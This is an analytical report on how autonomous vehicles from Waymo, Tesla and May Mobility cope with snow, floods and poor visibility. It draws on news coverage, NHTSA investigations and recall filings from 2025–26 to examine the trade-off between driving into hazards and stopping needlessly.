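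The third step is the critical one for caution. A generated street can look realistic without containing any information about grip. The same white surface could have a μ of 0.3 or 0.1, and the lower value triples the braking distance. The friction value has to come from another source, such as measurements from a closed course or a tyre model that varies grip from run to run. If the simulated car grips snow as well as it grips asphalt, training will teach the policy to recognise the snowy road but maintain its usual speed.

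A generative model also depends on its own training data. It may simulate common kinds of snow well but get a rare condition wrong, such as thin ice under slush, and the driving policy is then trained on that error. Checking for such errors requires real examples of the rare condition, but simulation was used because those examples are scarce.

### The winter of 2025–26

Waymo tested in several snowy cities during the winter of 2025–26. In Philadelphia, people had begun driving its cars the previous summer, and in December the cars started driving autonomously with a person at the wheel (Hunt, 2026). Its cars in Minneapolis also had a driver behind the wheel, according to MPR News' *Waymo is coming to Minneapolis* (2025). Test cars had been in metropolitan Detroit since November.

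Westword reports that by March 2026 a dozen Waymo vehicles had spent five months mapping Denver with employees in the driver's seat, and had encountered hardly any winter weather. Denver should have been one of the most useful places to practise winter driving, but it had its hottest, driest winter in nearly a century.

Waymo replied that the whole fleet benefits from what one vehicle learns, whether in Minneapolis snowstorms or record cold in Florida. Fish reports the same statement in *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout*. The argument is reasonable for anything that depends on the tyres, because packed snow is no more slippery in Colorado than elsewhere, but it is weaker for how a city deals with snow. Zhu told Westword that autonomous vehicles struggle with inconsistent ploughing and partly covered roads, and Waymo told Hunt that it was still learning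 how each city responds to snow, including its road maintenance and closures.

On 3 March 2026, Waymo released videos of its cars driving in wintry conditions in Denver, Detroit, Houston, New York, Philadelphia and Washington. They show that the cars can follow a snowy street, at least with a person ready to take over. However, Waymo chose the footage, and Hunt notes that the Philadelphia clip shows a lightly dusted, freshly ploughed street. Conditions in New York, Denver and Detroit looked tougher.

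Waymo told Hunt that its cars could already steer around snowbanks, but that it was still refining where to drop passengers off when a snowbank lines the kerb. A rider who finds a snowbank outside the door can tap a button to make the car pull further ahead. The company was also adjusting its charging schedules for freezing weather.

### Driverless service in Denver

Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced in July that its cars would soon drive in Denver with no specialist at the wheel, at first for employees. Chuang's *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"* (2026) reported that by mid-August, dozens of the new Ojai vans, which use the sixth-generation system, had been driving employees for more than a month. Public rides started in September. On launch day, Prentzel reported in The Colorado Sun that the service covered 60 square miles, slightly more than city officials had said in November.

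Denver gets about 56 inches (142 cm) of snow a year, compared with under 5 inches (13 cm) in Nashville, the coldest city Waymo served before Denver. The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*, the source of these figures, reports that the company did not say whether the cars would drive in snow. In late November 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* described Waymo as still testing its vehicles in snow and winter conditions. The launch therefore shows that Waymo trusts its cars to carry the public in Denver, but not necessarily in a snowstorm.

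Waymo claims in *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) that its cars have 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers. Even if that figure is right, it comes from cities with little or no snow, so it does not settle how safely the cars drive in snow.

Denver's police had responded to four crashes involving Waymo vehicles by November 2026, a lieutenant told a council committee. All four caused only property damage, Waymo wasn't at fault in any of them, and three were hit-and-runs by other drivers. Winter risk can't be estimated from this record without the distance driven in snow, and most of the record comes from an unusually dry year. Denver7 reports that state law prevents the city from requiring companies to share any data, including that distance.

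At the same briefing, a transportation official said that Waymo cars had driven into active paving operations, including wet asphalt. In January, Nathir Rawashdeh of Michigan Technological University had described a similar hazard in The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Waymo is coming. How will robocars deal with wintry Minneapolis roads?* (2026). He said a person would hopefully see a wet-concrete sign and keep off a newly poured road, but an autonomous vehicle might not read the sign. Tens of thousands of miles of winter practice would not help much with this hazard, because software that can distinguish snow, slush and ice won't necessarily avoid fresh asphalt.

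When a car's software can't determine what to do, it can contact remote staff for advice. Bryan reported for Denver7 that on a test ride in August, a Waymo car connected with the company's remote support team after tree trimmers blocked a side street, then made a three-point turn. Remote support should also work when snow blocks a street, because the car can wait for an answer, but it can't help with a skid, which ends before anyone can respond.

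The next evidence on winter driving may come from Detroit. Waymo began testing there without a person at the wheel in October 2026 and offered rides only to employees, according to *Waymo begins fully autonomous testing in Detroit, other northern cities*. The company gave no date for public service, but Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at Telemetry, expected limited service by the end of the year and a wider opening early in 2027.

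### Where the caution comes from

Waymo's winter measures draw on several of the five sources of caution.

| Measure | Source of caution |
|---|---|
| Adjusting to a surface labelled snow, slush or ice | Condition-specific rule or training on snowy drives, depending on how the label affects speed |
| Slowing when traction falls | Rule for low grip, whatever causes it |
| Slowing for a slippery patch that another car reported | Rule for low grip, with the warning supplied by the fleet |
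| Training on snowy drives | Learned from data, so snow is no longer novel |
| Coming to a safe stop when the weather deteriorates | Limit of the operational design domain |
| Pausing service | Operator's decision |
| Heating and cleaning the sensors | None, since these keep the car driving |

The traction response is the most general item in the table because it could work on spilled oil as well as on ice, provided the car detects the loss of grip in time. Waymo has not explained whether the resulting speed changes come from hand-written rules or a learned network, and a passenger could not tell which.

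Waymo does not mention pessimistic planning or a rule to slow down whenever the system is unsure in its account of its winter method, though it may use either one internally. It has not described anything that would make a car slow down in snow because several learned models disagreed about the danger, which is the mechanism studied in the formal work and the small experiments.

Pausing the service is the simplest measure and probably the most dependable. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* reports that the company monitors forecasts, alerts and live conditions and adjusts its operations to them. For snow, Chen said that Waymo may pause when roads become unsafe and most people stay at home. He expected this to be rare and to vary by city, since a light snowfall can stop traffic in one city and barely slow it in another. Waymo also told The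 Minnesota Star Tribune that it would follow local guidance.

Chen's standard would not stop the cars after an ordinary snowfall in Denver, because most people still drive then. But Waymo was still testing in such conditions in November. It could suspend the public service on those days until testing is complete, or it could let the cars drive more slowly, which is the only one of the two choices that would test the driving policy.

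Stopping in the middle of a journey is harder to get right. The Next Web compares Waymo's planned response to that of a motorcyclist who shelters under an overpass, which works if there is somewhere safe to stop. Where ploughs have filled the parking lane with snow, the car might have to stop in the only clear lane, creating a hazard for drivers who can't brake well.

Waymo suspended freeway driving in every state after California barred its cars from freeways over incidents near emergency vehicles and construction sites, the Los Angeles Times reports. This restriction should also help in snow, though that was not its purpose. On snow with a friction coefficient of 0.2, a car takes about 197 m to stop from 100 km/h and 49 m from 50 km/h, so keeping to slower streets avoids some of the worst winter cases. If a fleet did well in snow under this restriction, part of its success would be due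 to the operator's choice of roads rather than the driving policy.

Who sets these limits depends on where the car drives. Under Colorado law, Waymo certified its own technology as safe by checking a box, and no public official assessed it, according to Denver7. According to The Next Web, regulators in the European Union approve an automated system's operational design domain, which includes the weather in which it may drive. The vehicle must also perform a "minimum risk manoeuvre", such as a controlled stop, when it reaches the edge of that domain. Waymo plans to start a service in Munich in late 2027, so it may have to define its snow limits more precisely there than it has for Denver.

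### Cameras, lidar and radar in snow

Tesla relies on cameras alone, which it hopes will make large robotaxi fleets affordable. By November 2026, people were seeing its robotaxis in Detroit alongside Waymo's, according to WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026). Henry Payne, a car columnist at The Detroit News, told the station that the region's weather would help show how well both systems work outside the warmer places where they have mostly operated.

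Public evidence on how Tesla's system drives in snow tends to come from individual drives. Gizmodo's *Is Waymo Ready for the Icy Streets of Detroit and Denver?*, from late 2025, describes owners on Reddit who found Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance software, of little help in rough weather. One urged others not to rely on a robot in the snow. These complaints are weak evidence against the current version because they come from people who chose to post them and Tesla updates the software often.

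A few successful drives are weak evidence that a system handles snow reliably. A system that failed on one snowy trip in a hundred would still complete ten trips in a row about 90 per cent of the time. An ice track usually has no traffic or pedestrians, so a good drive there shows that the system can control the car on ice, but not that it would choose a sensible speed around other road users. Winter tyres could also account for much of a good result. A review would be more useful if it reported the tyres, how much grip the road had, every time the driver took over, and the car's speed on the same road when dry.

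Experts disagree about whether adding sensors makes a driving system more reliable. Phil Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Hawkins that cameras will have a lot of trouble with blowing snow and that radar will help. A system with several kinds of sensor should therefore work better in winter. But Tristan Swedish of the imaging company Ubicept argues in the Gizmodo article that "the more sensors you have the more likely you have to fail". He favours software that extracts more information from existing sensors. Ubicept develops such software, so he has a commercial interest in that approach.

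Both can be right. Suppose a car has three kinds of sensor, and snow disables each one independently 5 per cent of the time. At least one will be disabled 14 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for a car with only cameras, which supports Swedish. But all three will fail together only about 0.01 per cent of the time. The extra sensors help if the car can drive, or at least stop safely, with one sensor disabled. If it has to stop whenever any sensor fails, they make the service less reliable.

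The independence assumption is optimistic in a snowstorm, because wet snow can stick to every sensor at once. If that happened 2 per cent of the time, the chance of losing every sensor would be at least 2 per cent, however many the car had. This makes sensor wipers and heaters important. The simulator tests by Tao and colleagues also give some support to combining sensors.

Cost appears to be a weaker argument for camera-only systems than it used to be. Abuelsamid estimates that Waymo pays $60,000 to $70,000 for a finished Ojai, compared with $140,000 to $150,000 for the older Jaguar, and that its sixth-generation sensors and computers cost about half as much as those of the fifth generation. Waymo does not disclose its costs.

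In Axios' *Waymo needs way mo' time before Minnesota expansion* (2025), Rajesh Rajamani of the University of Minnesota points out that Waymo's cameras struggle to detect lane markings under snow. A car with a detailed map can locate the lane without seeing the paint, because it can work out its position by comparing buildings and other fixed objects with the map. However, drivers in deep snow often follow the tyre tracks of the car ahead, which may not match the painted lanes, so the mapped lane can be the wrong place to drive.

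None of these sensors measures the grip of the road ahead. Lidar and radar can help a car detect a pedestrian sooner through falling snow, which leaves more distance to stop. But the driving policy must still keep the car's speed low enough to stop within that distance.

### A shuttle service in a Minnesota winter

May Mobility runs autonomous vans with a person on board in Eden Prairie, Minnesota. The service had carried nearly 20,000 people between 127 fixed stops by mid-December 2025, The Minnesota Star Tribune reports. The head of the local transit agency said the vans drove themselves about 60 per cent of the time.

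May Mobility's staff drove the vans throughout the snowstorm of 9 December. They also take over on very cold days, because the manufacturer rates the sensors only down to 0 °F (−18 °C). The 60 per cent figure therefore describes the service as a whole, not its performance in heavy snow. The caution in the storm came from the staff, who enforced a limit on the operational design domain by driving the vans themselves.

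Mark Schmelzle, an engineer with the company, said that most ordinary takeovers happen because the van has trouble determining exactly where it is. Snow makes this harder because snowbanks, unlike buildings, change shape during the year. When the van compares its surroundings with a map made in October, the kerb may appear to have moved by a metre. This appearance shift can stop an automated vehicle long before grip becomes a problem.

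Jeremy Bos, also of Michigan Technological University, told the newspaper that autonomous vehicles are better and safer drivers than people in many circumstances but do not adapt to new situations. He wants operators to work out whether their vehicles can drive safely in conditions such as snow and black ice. May Mobility plans to remove the human driver eventually, and its vans will then need either a policy that can slow down for a storm or an operator willing to keep them off the road.

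## Official investigations and recalls after failures in bad conditions

When something goes wrong while a car is driving in bad conditions, government investigators can demand documents that the maker would not otherwise release. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, has that power.

Two recent cases involve opposite errors. Tesla's driver-assistance software allegedly kept driving when its cameras had a poor view of the road. Waymo's cars first drove into floodwater and later stopped in flooded streets and blocked traffic. Neither case involved snow, but snow could cause both problems. Falling snow can hide a vehicle from a camera as fog does, and a car that stops on a slippery street endangers the drivers behind it.

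### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software in October 2024, after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian and another caused an injury, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). The evaluation covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles.

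In March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* describes as a required step before it can seek a recall. By then it had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, and was examining six more incidents, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The estimated number of vehicles had risen to 3,203,754, but this included later model years, so the increase does not mean the problem had spread.

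When Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone in mid-2021, it added a degradation detection system meant to notice when the cameras' view has deteriorated and alert the driver. NHTSA alleges that in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

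If the software fails to detect a vehicle in fog, the planner receives the same information as it would on an empty road, so the car will keep its speed unless another signal indicates that visibility is poor. Pessimistic planning would not help if every model started from the same false information.

A last-moment alert doesn't leave the driver enough time to stop either. At 100 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels about 42 m before braking and another 56 m while braking on a dry road. To stop behind a stationary vehicle, the driver therefore needs the alert at least 3.5 seconds before the car would reach it. On snow with a friction coefficient of 0.2, the driver would need about 8.6 seconds.

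In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, NHTSA writes that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. The agency also asks why Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. Drivers are more likely to miss a less noticeable alert, although it annoys them less when it is a false alarm. The letter does not link this change to any particular crash.

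NHTSA has also narrowed its description of the alleged problem, from a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility (2024) to a failure to detect it and warn the driver (2026). The newer description sets a lower standard, because a system could meet it by warning the driver in time without slowing down. However, NHTSA also asks in the July letter whether the car brakes, slows or steers before it hands over control. Tesla's answer would be better evidence about how cautiously the system drives than its answers about alerts.

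### Tesla's update and its reply

Tesla began to develop an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, a day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them, if the cars had had it at the time. It would apparently have made no difference in the other six. NHTSA is concerned about both the original detector and the updated one. In March, the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had it.

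Tesla has also claimed a more fundamental improvement, saying in an April 2025 earnings call cited by NHTSA that "direct photon counting" eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. The term apparently refers to using the camera sensor's raw light readings. That could help with glare if detail in very bright scenes is lost in ordinary image processing. It would help less in thick fog or heavy snow, where much of the light from a hidden car never reaches the camera. In its July letter, NHTSA asks for test results and a list of the vehicles that have this feature.

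Another request concerns a document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla gave investigators. NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. The title suggests that someone at Tesla saw a safety benefit in radar, but it is weak evidence because the letter doesn't describe the document's argument or data.

In the letter, NHTSA also lists fifteen examples of public statements and asks Tesla whether each is accurate. One is a Tesla post claiming that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", which is the investigation's closest reference to snow. In another, Tesla writes that its global fleet covers half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and concludes that FSD can react safely to any strange scenario, however rare. This argument is weak because more driving leaves fewer conditions unfamiliar but does not show how the system reacts to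 those that remain. NHTSA also describes glare, fog and dust as relatively common, so a shortage of miles was probably not the main problem in these crashes.

Tesla did not immediately comment to Reuters or Bloomberg on the upgraded investigation, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026). Its general position is that FSD requires a "fully attentive" driver with hands on the wheel, as CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* reports. An attentive driver could catch many of the detector's failures, but the same article describes an NBC News report on 43 videos that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. The videos illustrate why a safety system that depends on attention needs a clear alert, although they can't show how common sleeping at the wheel is.

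NHTSA gave Tesla until 12 August 2026 to answer the letter, and Tesla does not appear to have published a reply. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the case as an engineering analysis. NHTSA has therefore raised a serious concern but has not concluded that FSD has a safety defect in poor visibility.

### A Waymo car that slowed down for a flood and drove in

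On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). Waymo's account is in its recall notice to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The water swept it into a creek, according to Claims Journal (2026).

Unlike Tesla's detector, Waymo's system recognised the hazard in time to respond. It slowed down, as a general rule to slow down when unsure would require, but this was the wrong response because slowing down does little about the main danger of deep water.

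Water lifts a car with a force equal to the weight of the water the car displaces. A two-tonne car with a base of 9 m² displaces about 0.9 tonnes for every 10 cm that the water rises above its underside. If no water leaked in, it would float at about 22 cm. At half that depth, its tyres would carry half their usual weight and have half their usual grip, while any current pushed the car sideways. Slowing down would not reduce the lift, restore the grip or stop the current, whereas on snow it always shortens the braking distance. A policy that learned from snow that slower is safer could therefore drive slowly into a flood, where the current could still sweep the car away.

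Waymo recalled 3,791 automated driving systems, all of its fifth- and sixth-generation systems capable of driverless operation. It estimated that all of them had the defect, which it described as slowing but not stopping on higher-speed roads when a flooded lane might be impassable. No car had to go to a garage. Waymo owns the whole fleet and applied an interim remedy on the day of the incident, four days before its safety board decided on the recall.

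The interim remedy used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when the cars could drive. As Waymo described it, the remedy did not change what a car would do when it reached a flooded road. Waymo was still developing the final remedy. In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told the company on 11 May to file an amended report once it could describe that remedy.

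### Floods that arrived before the alerts

Within a month, the restrictions failed to keep an unoccupied Waymo car from driving into floodwater. The car got stuck on 20 May, when a sudden storm flooded streets in Atlanta. According to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*, this happened before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert and before Waymo's other internal triggers could take effect.

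Rachael Knudsen, a videographer at the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, was in another Waymo car during the storm. In AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026), she describes getting stuck three times on a journey that should have taken 20 minutes and took two and a half hours:

- The car tried to pull over for safety and entered a flooded church car park. A remote agent had to reverse it out.
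- About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, jerked and stopped. It got out by itself after five to ten minutes.
- Under a bridge, it chose the right-hand lane, which held more water, although cars in the left-hand lane were getting through more easily. An agent reversed it out again.

This is one passenger's account, but it is unusually informative. In the church car park, a manoeuvre meant to be cautious took the car into the hazard. On the flooded road, the car apparently didn't even slow down, which was worse than the behaviour in San Antonio. Under the bridge, the software either missed or gave too little weight to the movement of other cars, which was a clue to the water's depth. The recall concerned higher-speed roads, so its new limits may not have covered some of these streets.

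Waymo told the newspaper that only one vehicle needed recovery and that the storm had temporarily delayed "a handful" of others. It also stressed how quickly the storm had developed, which explains why a restriction based on alerts failed but not why the cars drove into water already in front of them.

Waymo then stopped service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, having already paused it in San Antonio, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. The company said the Texas pauses were a precaution against forecast storms, according to the Associated Press' *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (2026). Waymo had previously suspended service in San Francisco on Christmas Day 2025 after a flash flood warning, as KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reports.

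### Cars standing in San Francisco's floods

On 18 November 2026, downtown San Francisco received 58.7 mm of rain, nearly as much as it averages in all of November, Infobae reports. Waymo had monitored the storm for hours and put fewer cars on the road, but it suspended service only after 11 a.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie said at least five Waymo cars stopped in flooded streets.

*Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a car that stopped in front of water spouting from manhole covers. Two lanes had flooded, and the car blocked one of the few lanes that vehicles could still use. The witness who filmed it wrote that this was the shallowest flooded lane. Across the city, a rider reported that his car had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half.

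Not entering the water was defensible. Muddy water hides the road surface, and a missing manhole cover could be dangerous even where the water is shallow. People misjudged the floods too. At about 10:35 that morning, firefighters rescued two people from cars stuck in floodwater elsewhere in the city.

The problem was where the car stopped and how long it stayed there. A car standing in one of the last passable lanes holds up everyone behind it, possibly including an ambulance. If other vehicles were crossing safely, stopping may also have added very little safety. It would have been better to stop earlier, with room to turn round, or to pull over to a dry kerb. On snow, stopping in the lane would also risk a rear-end collision, because a driver following at 50 km/h with a reaction time of one second needs about 63 m to stop at a friction coefficient of 0.2.

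Remote staff can resolve such a standstill, but not always quickly. Another passenger, Amy Gutiérrez, sat in a stopped car at a flooded intersection while other drivers honked. Infobae reports that Waymo's operators moved the car into the right-hand lane after half an hour of failed attempts.

A storm also makes many cars need help at once. Suppose a city has 500 cars, each car needs ten minutes of help once every 50 hours, and an agent can help one car at a time. About two agents are enough. If a storm makes every car need help twice an hour, the same fleet needs about 167 agents. The San Francisco rider whose car kept pulling over wrote that he could no longer reach support, and guessed that too many people were calling. Waymo has not confirmed that explanation, but a fleet running the same software in the same storm is likely to produce this kind of peak in requests.

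Waymo had faced a similar problem in December 2025, when a power cut left its cars blocking streets in San Francisco. The company writes in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its existing strategy had worked in smaller outages, and that it was now giving the cars specific information about outages so they could proceed more decisively.

Waymo stopped earlier for the next storm, pausing its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November because of forecasts of severe rain and very high tides, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). City officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel, which made the lack of robotaxis less disruptive. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo also wanted to keep roads clear for emergency crews. Pausing was probably Waymo's most cautious choice, because parked cars can't drive into floods or block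 lanes, but as with its snow policy, the caution came from the operator.

### Why curing one error can cause the other

The cases went wrong at different points between noticing a hazard and dealing with it.

| | Tesla in poor visibility | Waymo in San Antonio | Waymo in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the system register the hazard? | Allegedly not, or too late | Yes | Apparently yes |
| What did the car do? | Kept driving | Slowed down, then entered the water | Stopped |
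| What followed? | Nine crashes, one fatal | Floodwater swept an empty car into a creek | Cars blocked traffic and riders were stuck |

Waymo's cars may have become too cautious after the recall, but Waymo does not appear to have disclosed whether later software made them stop more readily. The same software could also have produced both errors, depending on the road, the speed and how the water looked.

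Even so, preventing one error tends in general to produce more of the other. Suppose a car can safely cross water up to 20 cm deep, and its depth estimates follow a bell curve around the true value. The table shows how often it would make each error at different settings.

| Typical error in the depth estimate | Car stops if the estimate exceeds | Drives into 30 cm of water | Stops at 10 cm of water |
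|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 20 cm | 16% | 16% |
| 10 cm | 5 cm | 0.6% | 69% |
| 5 cm | 20 cm | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Lowering the estimated water depth at which the car stops from 20 to 5 cm nearly eliminates the dangerous mistake of driving into deep water, but the car then also stops for most harmless water. Halving the error in the depth estimate reduces both mistakes. A company that has just lost a car in a creek can change the stopping depth in a day, but improving depth sensing could take years.

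The same trade-off affects Tesla's detector. A more sensitive setting would catch more fog but give more alerts in harmless glare. NHTSA asks Tesla for the detector's thresholds and for counts of its correct alerts, false alerts and misses. It also asks about every update since April 2023 that reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether any of them made the system miss more real cases. If Tesla has these figures, they would show whether Tesla improved the detector or only changed its threshold.

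A system that has to act on a poor estimate benefits from having more than two options. A car that can only cross or stand still will often make a serious mistake, but caution has fewer drawbacks if the car can also turn round, wait at the kerb or follow the tracks of a vehicle that has just crossed.

### Remedies for one named condition at a time

Waymo's interim flood remedy was a rule limiting access to faster roads where flash floods might occur, according to a company statement quoted by Transport Topics (2026). Waymo could apply the rule to every car within hours, and it does not depend on a car correctly judging the depth of muddy water at night.

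However, the rule depends on the weather and the map rather than on the water itself. AJC asked Waymo how a car would respond to a flood unrelated to weather, such as one from a broken water main, and Waymo did not answer. The same gap could matter in winter, when water from a broken main can freeze across a street on a clear night with no ice in the forecast.

Other Waymo recalls also each concern one specific situation. In September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) covers Waymo's June 2026 recall of 3,871 systems that might enter construction zones on freeways.

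In both the school bus case and the San Antonio flood, the car slowed for the hazard and then continued when it should have waited. This might be a coincidence, but it could also reflect a general weakness in how the system decides that it is safe to proceed. If so, separate fixes for buses and floods would leave that weakness in place for other hazards.

Recalls tend to produce narrow remedies because a company has to describe a specific defect and correction. A regulator can check whether cars still enter flooded roads much more easily than it can check a promise that they will be suitably cautious in any unfamiliar condition.

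Tesla's detector is supposed to be more general, responding to poor visibility whatever the cause, but it may be poor at recognising kinds of obstruction that are not in its training data. NHTSA asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust are in the data for training and testing two versions, the Legacy Vision Failsafe and the Vision Failsafe Ranker. This suggests that the detector is a classifier, a network trained on labelled examples. Its ability to notice heavy snow would then depend on whether the examples include snow or something that looks enough like it. A novelty detector based on disagreement in an ensemble would not need examples of each obstruction, though such detectors gave very mixed results in the tests on simulated and recorded driving.

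### What incident records leave out

Nine crashes are enough to justify an investigation, but calculating a crash rate also requires the distance FSD drove in comparably poor visibility, which is missing. If that distance were 1 million km, the rate would be 9 crashes per million km, higher than the snowstorm rate that Khattak and colleagues found. At 100 million km, it would be 0.09 per million km, well below their rate for clear conditions. Because the roads and the definitions of a crash differ, these comparisons show only how much the rate depends on the distance.

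NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024. The agency could use this to calculate a crash rate for FSD as a whole, but a rate for poor visibility would also require the distance driven in fog or glare. If Tesla used its detector to measure that distance, the total would omit any miles where the detector missed the fog or glare.

The number of crashes is uncertain too. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling kept it from consistently identifying all relevant crashes, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA learned of seven of the nine crashes from mandatory crash reports or the media, two from Tesla, and none from complaints. The count would not include crashes that nobody linked to FSD or to poor visibility.

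The San Francisco figures have the same problem. Waymo had reduced the number of cars on the road by an amount it did not disclose, so the percentage that were stranded is unknown. Five stranded cars would be 5 per cent of a fleet of 100 but 0.5 per cent of a fleet of 1,000. There is also no count of human drivers who stalled in the same streets. Videos are a poor basis for comparison because a driverless car that blocks traffic is likely to be filmed more than an ordinary car that does so.

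Records of failures also leave out the cases that a system handled well. Nobody files a crash report when a car slows down for fog and nothing happens, and a passenger may never know that the car took another street to avoid a flooded underpass. The public record would look the same whether the system handled two such cases well for every failure or a thousand.

Crash records also capture some errors better than others. In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA defines a crash as a physical impact that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death. This includes a car hitting a vehicle hidden in fog, but not a car blocking a flooded street for half an hour, unless its behaviour contributes to a collision. A company judged only by its crashes could improve its record by making its cars stop too often. The Los Angeles Times found that the vast majority of Waymo incidents in NHTSA's data caused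 no injuries, which indicates how severe the incidents were but not how often the cars stopped needlessly.

These records rarely show which part of the software failed. They establish that the San Antonio car detected the water and drove on, but Waymo's flood filing gives no cause for the defect. A learned network might have predicted that the car could cross, or an engineer might have written a rule that made it slow down but not stop.
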